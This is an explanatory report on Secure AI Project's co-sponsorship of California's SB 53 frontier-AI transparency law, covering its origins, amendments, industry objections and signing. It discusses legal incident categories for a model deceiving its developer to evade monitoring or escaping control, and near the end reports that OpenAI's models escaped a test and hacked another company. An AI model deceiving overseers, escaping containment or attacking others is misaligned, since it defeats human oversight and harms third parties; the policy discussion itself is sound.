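# Secure AI Project's co-sponsorship of California's SB 53

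## Secure AI Project and the origins of SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, carried the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, and protects whistleblowing employees from retaliation. Three outside organisations sponsored the bill: Encode, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project, a small and then very new nonprofit that works on AI safety policy.

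SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property loss, in a single incident of one of the listed kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. Earlier drafts set different thresholds.

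### The organisation and its founders

Nick Beckstead is Secure AI Project's co-founder and chief executive. In February 2025, the month before SB 53 reached its first committee, he described the group as recently founded. Its stated aim is to develop and argue for practical policies that reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI.

Beckstead earned a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers University and then held a research fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2014 he became an early employee of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organisation, where he managed grants and research in several areas, including machine learning for AI safety. He later ran another grantmaker, the Future Fund, and worked as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The other founder on record is Thomas Woodside, whom Encode AI (2025) described in a press release on SB 53 as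 Secure AI Project's co-founder and senior policy advisor.

### What a bill's sponsor does in California

In California, a bill's author is the legislator whose name is on it, and its sponsor is the person or group who brought the legislator the idea or the language (Micheli, 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*). Wiener was therefore SB 53's author, and the three organisations were its sponsors. In the US Congress, "sponsor" instead means the member whose name is on the bill.

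In *Groups as Lawmakers*, Kroeger (2022) used California bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 to show that outside groups sponsored 40% of the bills legislators introduced and more than 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills were still more likely to pass when she compared them with otherwise similar unsponsored bills. This doesn't establish that sponsorship causes bills to pass, because groups presumably prefer to back bills with good prospects, and matching can only correct for recorded differences.

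The amount of work a bill's sponsors do varies widely. Kroeger describes groups that write the legislation and then find a legislator to carry it. When the public broadcaster KQED asked Sacramento lobbying groups what sponsorship meant, Steve Smith of the California Labor Federation spoke of working closely with a bill's author and campaigning publicly for the bill, while David Wolfe of the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association said, "Sponsorship means we take ownership." KQED found no clear threshold for how much work makes a group a sponsor. Secure AI Project's title is therefore good evidence that it was a recognised partner in the effort to pass SB 53, but weak evidence about who wrote any particular clause, especially since it shared the title with two other groups.

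Encode, which also appears in the legislative record as Encode Justice, is a youth-led group that advocates for safe and responsible AI. Its vice president of public policy, Adam Billen, gave that description at a September 2025 hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. Economic Security California Action, under its director Teri Olle, focused on the part of the bill about public access to computing power.

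### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. His first, SB 1047, passed the Legislature in 2024 and went considerably further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to put a comprehensive safety and security protocol in place before training a model, and to build in the capability to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and implement reasonable safeguards, subject to third-party auditing. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee these requirements.

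Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes at length, he wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller and more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk or the data sensitive. In a further passage, included in the Assembly committee's analysis, he called for rules based on an empirical study of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and he did not think SB 1047 had that basis.

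He supported the bill's aim. "I agree with the author," he wrote, adding that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. This left Wiener an opening, but any bill confined to frontier models, as SB 53 is in its final form, would face the first complaint again. Wiener could still change how much the law required of frontier developers and the evidence supporting it.

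After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of experts that drew on empirical research, historical case studies and modelling. The group published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. The report recommended more openness from developers about their safety practices, a state system for reporting incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, and third-party evaluation of developers' models and safety claims. These measures produce information, and the report did not recommend the strictest part of SB 1047, a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

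### The bill of spring 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 without waiting for the report. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025 and its first amendment to 27 February. The February text covered whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster named CalCompute. Wiener told the Senate Governmental Organization Committee on 25 March that these were two of several aspects of SB 1047 that Newsom had not criticised in his veto message, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2025). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) notes that some AI safety advocates were disappointed that the new bill left out the earlier one's reporting and auditing requirements.

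The whistleblower part applied to any developer that had trained a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) with computing power costing at least $100 million. Such a company could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or a responsible colleague that its activities posed a "critical risk", or that it had made false or misleading statements about how it managed one. Nor could it punish them for doing so. The bill defined critical risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would result in over 100 people being killed or badly hurt, or in damage above $1 billion, by one of four routes:

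- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack;
- conduct by the model itself, with limited human intervention, that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it;
- the model evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill would also have required companies to set up an anonymous internal channel for such warnings, with monthly updates to the person who had raised the concern and quarterly reports to officers and directors. If an employee showed in court that whistleblowing had probably contributed to, for example, their dismissal, the company would have had to meet a much higher standard, proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

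SB 53 kept SB 1047's proposal for CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing platform, preferably within the University of California, that would give academics and startups the kind of processing power large companies buy for themselves. Olle told the committee that Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips needed for AI work, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. The bill created only a 14-member consortium to design the platform and report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and that provision would not take effect unless the Legislature appropriated money for it.

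The case for starting with whistleblowers was that the people working closest to a model will be the first to notice when it crosses a dangerous threshold. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made this argument when he testified alongside Olle. He added that the governor's Working Group had recently confirmed the need to protect these people. The group's final report was still about three months away, but supporters of SB 53 were already relying on the group's authority.

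The first two Senate committees recorded no opposition to this version, and both approved it 13–0. The full Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. The bill was then still about whistleblowers and computing resources, as Miller (2025) reported the next day in *California Senate advances bill protecting AI whistleblowers*. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of how senators regarded the duties that make up most of the eventual law. Eight senators voted against the bill when it returned to the Senate in September with those duties included.

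### When Secure AI Project became a sponsor

Secure AI Project co-sponsored this early, narrow version. The first legislative staff analysis of SB 53, written for a committee hearing on 25 March, lists the group as a "co-source" (a synonym for co-sponsor) with Encode and Economic Security California Action. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the analysis in full, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates it 20 March. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for 8 April names the same three sponsors and quotes a joint letter from their coalition supporting the whistleblower provisions.

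Secure AI Project had signed on as a co-sponsor by 20 March 2025, about a month after Beckstead was calling it recently founded. The analyses don't show exactly when it joined, because staff wrote none before that date. They also don't show whether the group contributed to the January bill or the February amendment, or joined once the text existed.

Secure AI Project played a small public role at the first hearing. Each side could call two main witnesses for two minutes apiece, and Wiener chose Olle and Greenblatt. Doug Subers then stated Secure AI Project's "strong support" in a single sentence. He did not mention that the group was a sponsor, although the lobbyist who spoke just before him had introduced her clients, Encode and Economic Security California Action, as co-sponsors. The omission was probably accidental, since the written analysis already listed all three groups as sponsors.

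### The July expansion

Wiener changed the nature of the bill with amendments in the Assembly on 8 July 2025, a few weeks after the Working Group's final report. The timing was also partly due to events in Congress, where a proposal to block state AI legislation for a decade had just collapsed. Encode AI, which had organised open letters against the proposal, cited its defeat when welcoming the amendments on 9 July.

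Wiener kept the whistleblower protections and CalCompute and added duties for "large developers", now defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold replaced the $100 million test and has the advantage of not shifting with the price of chips. According to the Assembly committee's staff, the new text required a large developer to write, follow and publish a "safety and security protocol" (the final law's "frontier AI framework"). The protocol had to describe in specific detail how the developer tested its models for catastrophic risk, what it did to reduce that risk, how it secured unreleased models against theft, and how far it used outside assessors. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer also had to publish a transparency report containing the results of its risk assessments and, if the release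 posed a catastrophic risk, its reasons for going ahead.

Developers also had 15 days to tell the Attorney General about any critical safety incident. These incidents included theft of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), harm from a catastrophic risk that had materialised, loss of control of a model that led to injury or damage, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. A separate clause forbade materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

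The July text also changed the spring definition of that risk, from whether a model would *result in* mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage to whether it would *materially contribute* to them. The new standard is easier to satisfy when a human attacker does most of the harm. The threshold stayed at 100 people in July and fell to 50 before the bill passed.

The July bill still set no safety standard. It required developers to say whether and how they managed catastrophic risk, but left those decisions to them. This was the main difference from SB 1047, which would have let the state object to a model's release. The bill also partly addressed Newsom's complaint about smaller models. If the Attorney General concluded that developers with fewer resources, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to send the Legislature a proposal for dealing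 with it, but he could not extend the law to them on his own authority.

Both Encode and Secure AI Project endorsed the new text the day after it appeared. Woodside linked it to the Working Group's report, which he said had "underscored the growing consensus" that transparency about the largest developers' safety practices was important. Secure AI Project, which had signed on to a whistleblower bill in March, was now sponsoring California's main attempt to regulate frontier AI. Industry associations that had ignored the first version were preparing to oppose the new one.

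## Secure AI Project's case for the bill

Secure AI Project argued for the expanded bill mostly in writing. In July 2025, it and a coalition of advocacy groups sent a letter of support to the Assembly's privacy committee, whose staff quoted it at length in their analysis. The sponsors then adapted the letter for the Assembly Appropriations Committee, in a version dated 7 August with 34 signatories. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project signed first, followed by Nathan Calvin of Encode and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action. The four main arguments are almost word for word the same in both letters. The signatures show which positions Secure AI Project endorsed, but not who drafted the letters.

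The group said very little at the privacy committee's two hearings on the expanded bill. On 16 July, Wiener's witnesses were Olle and Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur whose company built what became Google Docs. Meagan Subers registered Secure AI Project's support in one sentence, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Doug Subers did the same on 11 September, according to CalMatters' transcript of that hearing.

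### The case for disclosure

Large AI developers warn that their systems could pose serious risks, and they have promised to address them. The sponsors began their letters by pointing out that no rule required these companies to tell the public how they were managing the risks, or to report serious incidents. They quoted the Working Group's view that there was "unclear but growing evidence" for some risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They wrote that SB 53 would help gather more evidence.

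The sponsors treated thin evidence as a reason to require disclosure, whereas opponents of regulation often treat it as a reason to wait. This was also a good answer to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, because a disclosure law can produce some of the evidence that a stricter law would need.

Woodside gave a technical reason why outsiders know so little. In August 2025 he told San Francisco Public Press that the striking abilities of the latest chatbots are "emergent", meaning that developers don't program them directly. Dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, arise from the same training process. Developers therefore have to test a finished model to find out what it can do, and everyone else depends on them to share the results. Woodside had already said that the bill would give "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems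 secure" when Encode AI announced the July amendments.

### Published safety protocols

The sponsors' first argument was for the safety and security protocol. They cited the Working Group's view that nobody can understand how developers manage risk without knowing what the risks are, what the developers do about them, and how the two relate. Besides testing, risk reduction, security and the use of outside assessors, the text of 8 July required the protocol to explain:

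- which models, if any, the developer left out because they posed no material catastrophic risk;
- how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments;
- how it would watch for and respond to critical safety incidents, including whom it would notify and when;
- how it would test for catastrophic risk from models it used internally, including the risk of a model getting around oversight;
- how it decided that a modified model had changed enough to need a new assessment and transparency report.

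A developer that made a material change to its protocol had 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It could redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It then had to describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allowed, and keep the full text for five years.

The sponsors said the requirements on internal use and cybersecurity came directly from the Working Group's report. The group had warned that sufficiently capable systems might learn to deceive their overseers, which can happen before a company releases them. The sponsors traced other requirements to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores AI companies on 100 indicators of openness.

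The sponsors stressed that the bill set no technical standards. Instead, as the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained at the July hearing, companies would define their own protocols, make them public, "and then they will have to follow them." This duty gave the bill its force, but a company could reduce its legal exposure by promising less. The bill countered this only indirectly, by requiring "specific detail" and by exposing weak protocols to public criticism. The committee's July amendments went a little further. Developers would still choose the thresholds at which they would consider a model dangerous, but they would have to state them, along with how they would test for them and what they would do if a model reached one.

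### Transparency reports at release

A protocol describes what a company intends to do, while the transparency report was meant to show what the company had found in a particular model. To argue for the report, the sponsors relied on the Working Group's argument that disclosing pre-release tests is vital because the results are early signs of a model's effects on society and people may take them as assurances of safety.

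The bill addressed false assurance by requiring developers to disclose details of outside assessments. A developer that hired a third party to assess a model had to publish the results, how much access the assessor had before release, whether the assessor was independent, and what restrictions the developer had placed on the work or on the assessor's freedom to discuss it. Readers could then give less weight to a clean result if, for example, the assessor had only two days' access and no right to publish.

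The sponsors also defended a clause requiring developers to explain why they decided to release a model. They based it on the Working Group's call for openness about "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. But the text of 8 July required an explanation only if the release "would pose a catastrophic risk". Few companies would publish that conclusion about their own product, so most could have avoided the clause. The committee's amendments removed the condition.

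### Incident reports

The sponsors' third argument was for the duty to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Two of the four original incident types, materialised catastrophic risk and loss of control, required actual harm. The other two, unauthorised access to a model's weights and deception by a model, could qualify before anyone was hurt, so reporting them could give the state time to prevent a disaster.

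The deception category is the least familiar. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from September 2025, illustrates it with a model that has safeguards against helping to build a bioweapon. If, during routine testing, the developer caught the model lying about how well those safeguards worked, and the lie materially increased the risk of catastrophe, the developer would have to report it. The July text didn't yet include the condition about increased risk. It exempted tests designed to provoke deception, so researchers studying the problem would not have to report experiments that succeeded in provoking it.

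Each report would give the date, a short description, and the reasons the event qualified. Members of the public could submit reports too, but the Attorney General would have to review only those from developers. The Working Group had recommended this mix of compulsory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users, and the sponsors said SB 53 took "exactly this approach".

That is true of who would report, but less true of the incidents they would report. The Working Group drew on other industries, where monitoring turns up near misses and "unforeseen hazards". A closed list of four incident types will miss a hazard that nobody thought to include. The sponsors praised the list for being "tightly defined", which made the duty clearer and cheaper to meet but gave up some of the learning they wanted.

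The 15-day limit for reporting incidents was also generous compared with the 72 hours allowed by New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision. The committee's amendments kept this limit but required developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### Whistleblower protection

In the spring letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted, the sponsors pointed out that company contracts might stop AI researchers and engineers from reporting a danger. By July they could also cite the Working Group's observation that conduct may be plainly risky, and may break a company's own policies, without breaking any law. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report violations of the law, so it would often not cover warnings about such conduct.

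SB 53 closed this gap in two ways. It kept the spring bill's protection for employees who warned of a severe risk, whether or not the company was breaking the law, and it also protected employees who reported violations of SB 53's own transparency rules. The Working Group's example was a company that releases a model without following its safety policy. Because SB 53 would require large developers to follow their protocols, an employee who reported such a release would be reporting a violation of the law. The whistleblower clause gave the state a way to learn of breaches that published documents would never reveal, and I think it is the strongest part of the sponsors' case.

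The July text defined "employee" to include freelancers and board members, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. It also barred contracts that would silence outside firms hired to assess such risks. Like the spring text, it did not protect disclosures to the press. The September amendments removed the protection for contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

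### What the bill would add to voluntary promises

The sponsors called the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", which raises the question of why a law is needed.

Leading developers published some uncomfortable findings without a law requiring it. Google disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for assisting serious cyberattacks. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. But a company can abandon a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient, and its competitors do not have to adopt it. In the July press release, the sponsors said SB 53 would turn the promises of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law and "level the playing field".

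Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, made this argument most fully when it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. It argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Requiring every large developer to disclose would prevent any of them from gaining an advantage by withholding information.

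The argument is plausible, though Anthropic gave no example of a company that had already cut back. Anthropic also had an interest, because a rule that matches its existing practice is less of a burden for it than for a rival without that practice. It endorsed a later text, under which developers would send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments instead of publishing the assessments. Its support is therefore not direct evidence that the duties in the July text were minimal.

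The sponsors' word "minimal" best fits the bill's protocols and transparency reports. The sponsors themselves wrote in their letters that companies had no obligation to report serious incidents, so requiring reports within 15 days was a real addition, as were the new legal rights for whistleblowers. They used the word again in their August letter, even though the committee had added annual independent audits starting in 2030.

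The sponsors also argued in that letter that the bill would cost the state little, because civil penalties would more than cover the cost of any successful enforcement, but they gave no figures. The amended bill capped penalties for the least serious violations at $10,000, which would not pay for much litigation against a large AI company.

### The burden on smaller companies

Both letters include a promise that SB 53 "would impose no burden on smaller companies". But the bill's 8 July text had no company-size test, only the computing threshold. The sponsors inferred that only large companies would meet the threshold, because training at that scale cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

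This was a reasonable description of the industry in 2025, but the bill didn't guarantee it. A startup can raise a lot of money before it earns any, and the price of computing power tends to fall. At the July hearing, Assemblymember Diane Dixon raised the case of smaller companies that attract a billion dollars in funding. The committee's amendments added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, expressly to spare smaller startups. The August letter still described the bill's scope by computing power alone, so it left out the revenue condition, which was the best evidence for its claim. The claim became less accurate in September, when amendments added lighter disclosure duties for frontier developers below a new revenue threshold.

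### How closely the bill followed the report

The sponsors acknowledged that the Working Group had endorsed no particular bill, but they called its report the foundation of SB 53. The four duties they discussed closely match the report. They quoted the report more selectively on the bill's scope. They cited its advice that lawmakers should be able to update or replace thresholds, and noted that the Attorney General could revise the definition of a large developer. They did not quote its conclusion that computing power, if lawmakers used it at all, might work best as an "initial filter" for finding developers who deserved closer scrutiny. Their model for CalCompute was a similar project in New York, and they cited no passage of the report to support it.

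The largest omission was third-party evaluation. The Working Group had called it "essential" because disclosure can reveal only what developers know, and developers alone can't fully understand such a new technology. Outside evaluators are more numerous, have more varied backgrounds and are independent of the company. The July bill required developers to say whether and how they used outside evaluators, but a developer could comply by saying it used none. The sponsors said the report rested on the principle of "trust but verify", but the four recommendations they listed relied mostly on whistleblowers for verification.

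Committee staff wrote that the bill did "not yet" address this part of the report. The audits they proposed would only partly address it, because an auditor would check whether a company had followed its own protocol, while the Working Group also wanted outsiders to examine the risks of the models themselves. In the August letter, the sponsors mentioned the audits in one sentence of their opening summary and gave no argument for them.

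## The industry's objections, the amendments and the signing

SB 53 attracted far less organised opposition than its predecessor, SB 1047. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition to SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed nine opponents of SB 53. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and allied trade groups, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote jointly to take the softer position of "oppose unless amended". Johnson, in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, also counted OpenAI among the opponents, who wanted Congress to set a national policy instead.

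### The case against the bill

The CalChamber coalition's most persuasive objection concerned which developers the bill covered. A model's danger depends on what it can do, and its developer's size is a poor guide to that. The coalition cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company it considered small but able to build models as capable as those of large developers. It could also quote sources the sponsors themselves relied on. Newsom's veto message had warned about smaller, specialised models, and the Working Group had called generic thresholds based on a developer's characteristics "generally undesirable". Such thresholds could miss small companies with influential models and catch large firms from other industries that were only exploring AI. The coalition also called computing power a flawed proxy for risk, saying it ignored capabilities and might soon be obsolete.

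The gap was real, but the coalition's alternative, a law that applied above some level of capability, would have had to require tests before anyone knew whom it covered. A company can work out its computing power and revenue in advance, but it can find out what a model can do only by testing it. Covering small developers would also have added to the burden on startups, one of the Chamber of Progress's complaints.

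The Chamber of Progress made a weaker version of the argument about scope. In a July letter, it objected to an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but Wiener had already replaced that with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The association also criticised the protocols and transparency reports that the July text had introduced, so it had probably updated an older letter and missed the passage on cost. Legislative staff were still reprinting the July letter in September.

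CalChamber's coalition and the Chamber of Progress both called the definitions vague. The coalition complained that the July text's terms "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability" overlapped. Dangerous capabilities included the ability to "assist in a cyberattack", which ordinary software also has. The coalition wanted the bill to adopt the Working Group's test of marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what society already accepts from tools such as search engines. The Chamber of Progress worried that companies could be investigated over what a model might enable. That would have been a stronger objection to SB 1047, which could have stopped a release. Under SB 53, the definitions mainly determined what a developer had to write about, although they also governed incident reports and whistleblowing.

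The coalition also objected on security grounds, comparing the bill to making a bank publish the location of its cameras, its guards' protocols and how often it emptied the vault. The July text allowed developers to redact sensitive material, but the Chamber of Progress replied that describing and justifying each redaction could itself reveal sensitive information. The coalition added that a developer might be tied to a published safeguard after a better one became available. This was less of a problem, since the bill let developers revise their protocols.

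The coalition also feared that original developers would be held responsible for other people's modifications. Outside companies routinely fine-tune models (train them further for a particular purpose), and once a developer releases a model's weights publicly, it can't monitor every copy. The coalition therefore called it "infeasible" to report incidents involving systems that a developer doesn't control. This was a good point, though the reporting deadline started only on the day the developer discovered the incident.

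Finally, the coalition wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and it wanted the law enforced only against material failures. In September it objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error.

### The July and September amendments

In July, Wiener and the Assembly privacy committee agreed on a first round of changes, most of which made the bill stricter. Besides stating their capability thresholds, developers would have to report to the Attorney General the first time a model crossed certain ones. They would also have to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model under their control. This round also added the 24-hour notice of imminent danger and lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

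The annual audits starting in 2030 were the largest addition. The auditor would have checked a developer's compliance, judged whether its protocol was clear enough to assess, and sent a summary to the Attorney General. The committee's July analysis compared unaudited developers to students grading their own exams. Staff chose 2030 because few qualified AI auditors existed yet.

The same round of amendments set the penalties, which the 8 July text had left blank. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody would carry a penalty of up to $10,000, and a first offender would have 30 days to fix it. The maximum rose to $100,000 if the violation was knowing or dangerous, but not both. If it was both, the maximum was $1 million for the first such violation and $10 million for any later one. The main concession to business was the new revenue floor of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently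 mentioned in its proposal for a transparency framework.

The second round of amendments narrowed the bill in two steps. The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it with amendments on 29 August. An Assembly floor analysis of the amended text, dated 2 September, gives a revenue threshold of $500 million and no longer lists the audits. The Attorney General would still receive incident reports and could still redefine which developers the bill covered, a power CalChamber's coalition had objected to as "unfettered authority". Wiener's floor amendments of 5 September sent incident reports to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) instead, and had the Department of Technology recommend new definitions to the Legislature each year.

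The staff analyses don't explain the move to OES. In July, committee staff had questioned whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond quickly to an incident. The state's Department of Justice had also estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to carry out its duties under the bill, and said it couldn't absorb the cost.

The table compares the main objections with the changes and with the law as enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

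| Industry objection | Change | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer size is a poor proxy for risk | Revenue floor of $100 million in July, $500 million in September | Basic duties above 10^26 FLOP; heaviest duties only with revenue above $500 million |
| Vague, overlapping definitions | "Dangerous capability" merged into "catastrophic risk"; new exclusions | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident of a listed kind |
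| Detailed disclosure helps attackers | No more "specific detail"; internal-use assessments no longer public | Published framework and summaries of risk assessments; confidential internal-use summaries to OES |
| Original developers answer for others' modifications | Exclusion for harm in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute | No general exemption for models that outsiders have modified |
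| Steep penalties, no right to cure | Tiers up to $10 million and a limited 30-day cure in July; both gone in September | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity; no right to cure |
| 15 days is too rigid for incident reports | Permission to amend a report later | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger |
| Contractors should not count as employees | Contractors removed from the whistleblower chapter | Special protection only for employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

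The coalition got much of what it had asked for. It had suggested that developers rely on model cards, the documents they already publish with new models, and give only a high-level summary of their evaluations and any third-party involvement. The final law is very close to that. It also excludes publicly available information and lawful federal activity from catastrophic risk, both of which were on the coalition's July list. The law only partly adopted a third exclusion on the list, for cyber threats. The July text covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, while the final text covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs the model would therefore probably fall outside that part of the definition.

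The coalition did less well on scope and penalties. Wiener raised the revenue floor, which moved the bill further from the risk-based test the coalition wanted. The lower maximum penalty was also a smaller concession than it looks, because the $10 million cap had applied only to repeated violations that were both knowing and dangerous. The cap for a first violation of that kind stayed at $1 million. The maximum for a late document rose from $10,000, with a chance to correct the error, to $1 million without one. A court would still have to set the amount according to the violation's severity, so a fine near the cap for a clerical mistake is unlikely.

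### How the changes affect two cases

The July text would have required a large developer to tell the Attorney General within 15 days of discovering that its frontier model's weights had been stolen, even if nobody had been harmed. Under the final law, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so the developer has no statutory duty to report other thefts to OES.

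The 24-hour rule doesn't require a report either. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a theft that hasn't hurt anyone is not yet such an incident, however dangerous the thieves are. The state could still learn of the theft through the developer's framework, which must describe its cybersecurity practices and which the developer must follow. If the framework promised to report thefts, the developer could face a penalty for not doing so. An employee responsible for these risks could also warn the Attorney General, with protection from retaliation, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the theft created a specific and substantial danger to the public. The sponsors had argued for mandatory incident reports, but in this case the final law relies on the developer's own promises or an employee's initiative.

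A developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with its affiliates, had $300 million in revenue the previous year would have been a "large developer" both before and after the committee's July amendments. It would therefore have had the full set of duties, including the audits.

Under the final law it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It doesn't need a framework, an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, or summaries of its risk assessments. It must still report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, respect the whistleblower protections, and publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model. Wiener told the privacy committee that companies in this position would have to disclose "basic high level safety details", according to CalMatters' transcript. The items the law lists are more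 basic than that and include no risk assessment: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

The law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If the $300 million company failed to report an incident, it would break the law, but the Attorney General could not seek the $1 million penalty. Employees could still sue it for retaliation. The final law does, however, impose some duties on frontier developers with revenue below $100 million, which the July amendments had left out altogether.

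### Secure AI Project's part in the amendments

Secure AI Project's documented role consists of its sponsorship, the letters it signed, Woodside's public statements and its brief declarations of support at hearings. No known source credits the group with any specific wording or amendment.

The evidence about the governor's office is better. Encode told Johnson that the office had helped shape the final amendments, and Wiener said at the hearing on 11 September that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" on the floor amendments. "Stakeholders" could include the sponsors, and Encode evidently knew something about the negotiations, but neither point shows what Secure AI Project asked for or agreed to.

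Several provisions that the sponsors had defended in their letters were gone by September, including the duty to explain a decision to release a model and the Attorney General's power to update the bill's scope. The pressure to remove them probably came from others, though the evidence for this is weak. Secure AI Project remained a sponsor, so it presumably thought the narrower bill was still worth passing.

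Secure AI Project's published letter doesn't show what the group thought of the changes. On 12 September, Senate floor staff quoted the letter first among the arguments in support, but it was still the July version, which said the Attorney General would receive the incident reports and could redefine a large developer. That description was out of date, as was the Chamber of Progress's argument against the bill, which senators also had in front of them.

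### Passage and signing

The privacy committee approved the amended bill 12–1 on 11 September, and the full Assembly passed it 59–7 the next day, according to LegiScan. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 29–8 on 13 September, according to its *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, Beckstead's former employer, thought Newsom was more likely to sign SB 53 than SB 1047 because SB 53 required only transparency and relied on the recommendations of the governor's own Working Group, according to its newsletter, *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

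Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September and said it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes Wiener thanking him for "working with us to refine the legislation". It also quotes the Working Group's three leaders but doesn't mention any of the sponsors.

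Another sponsor, Economic Security California Action, did credit Secure AI Project but got its name wrong. *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the signing as the end of a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener, Economic Security California Action, Encode and "Safe AI Project". Secure AI Project was too new to have taken part in most of a campaign that long.

Sneha Revanur of Encode said California had shown that "it's possible to lead on AI safety without stifling progress", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. In a statement from the Economic Security Project, Olle said the state now had "an investment in the computing power" for public-interest AI. This claim was premature because the law itself gave CalCompute no money.

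## What the law's first year shows about the disputed points

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. By late July, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company, an incident the law didn't require it to report. The attack produced a good deal of evidence about incident reporting and outside checks. There is much less evidence on whether the law covers the right developers, and the argument over a federal standard still rests mostly on predictions.

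### Disclosure without outside checks

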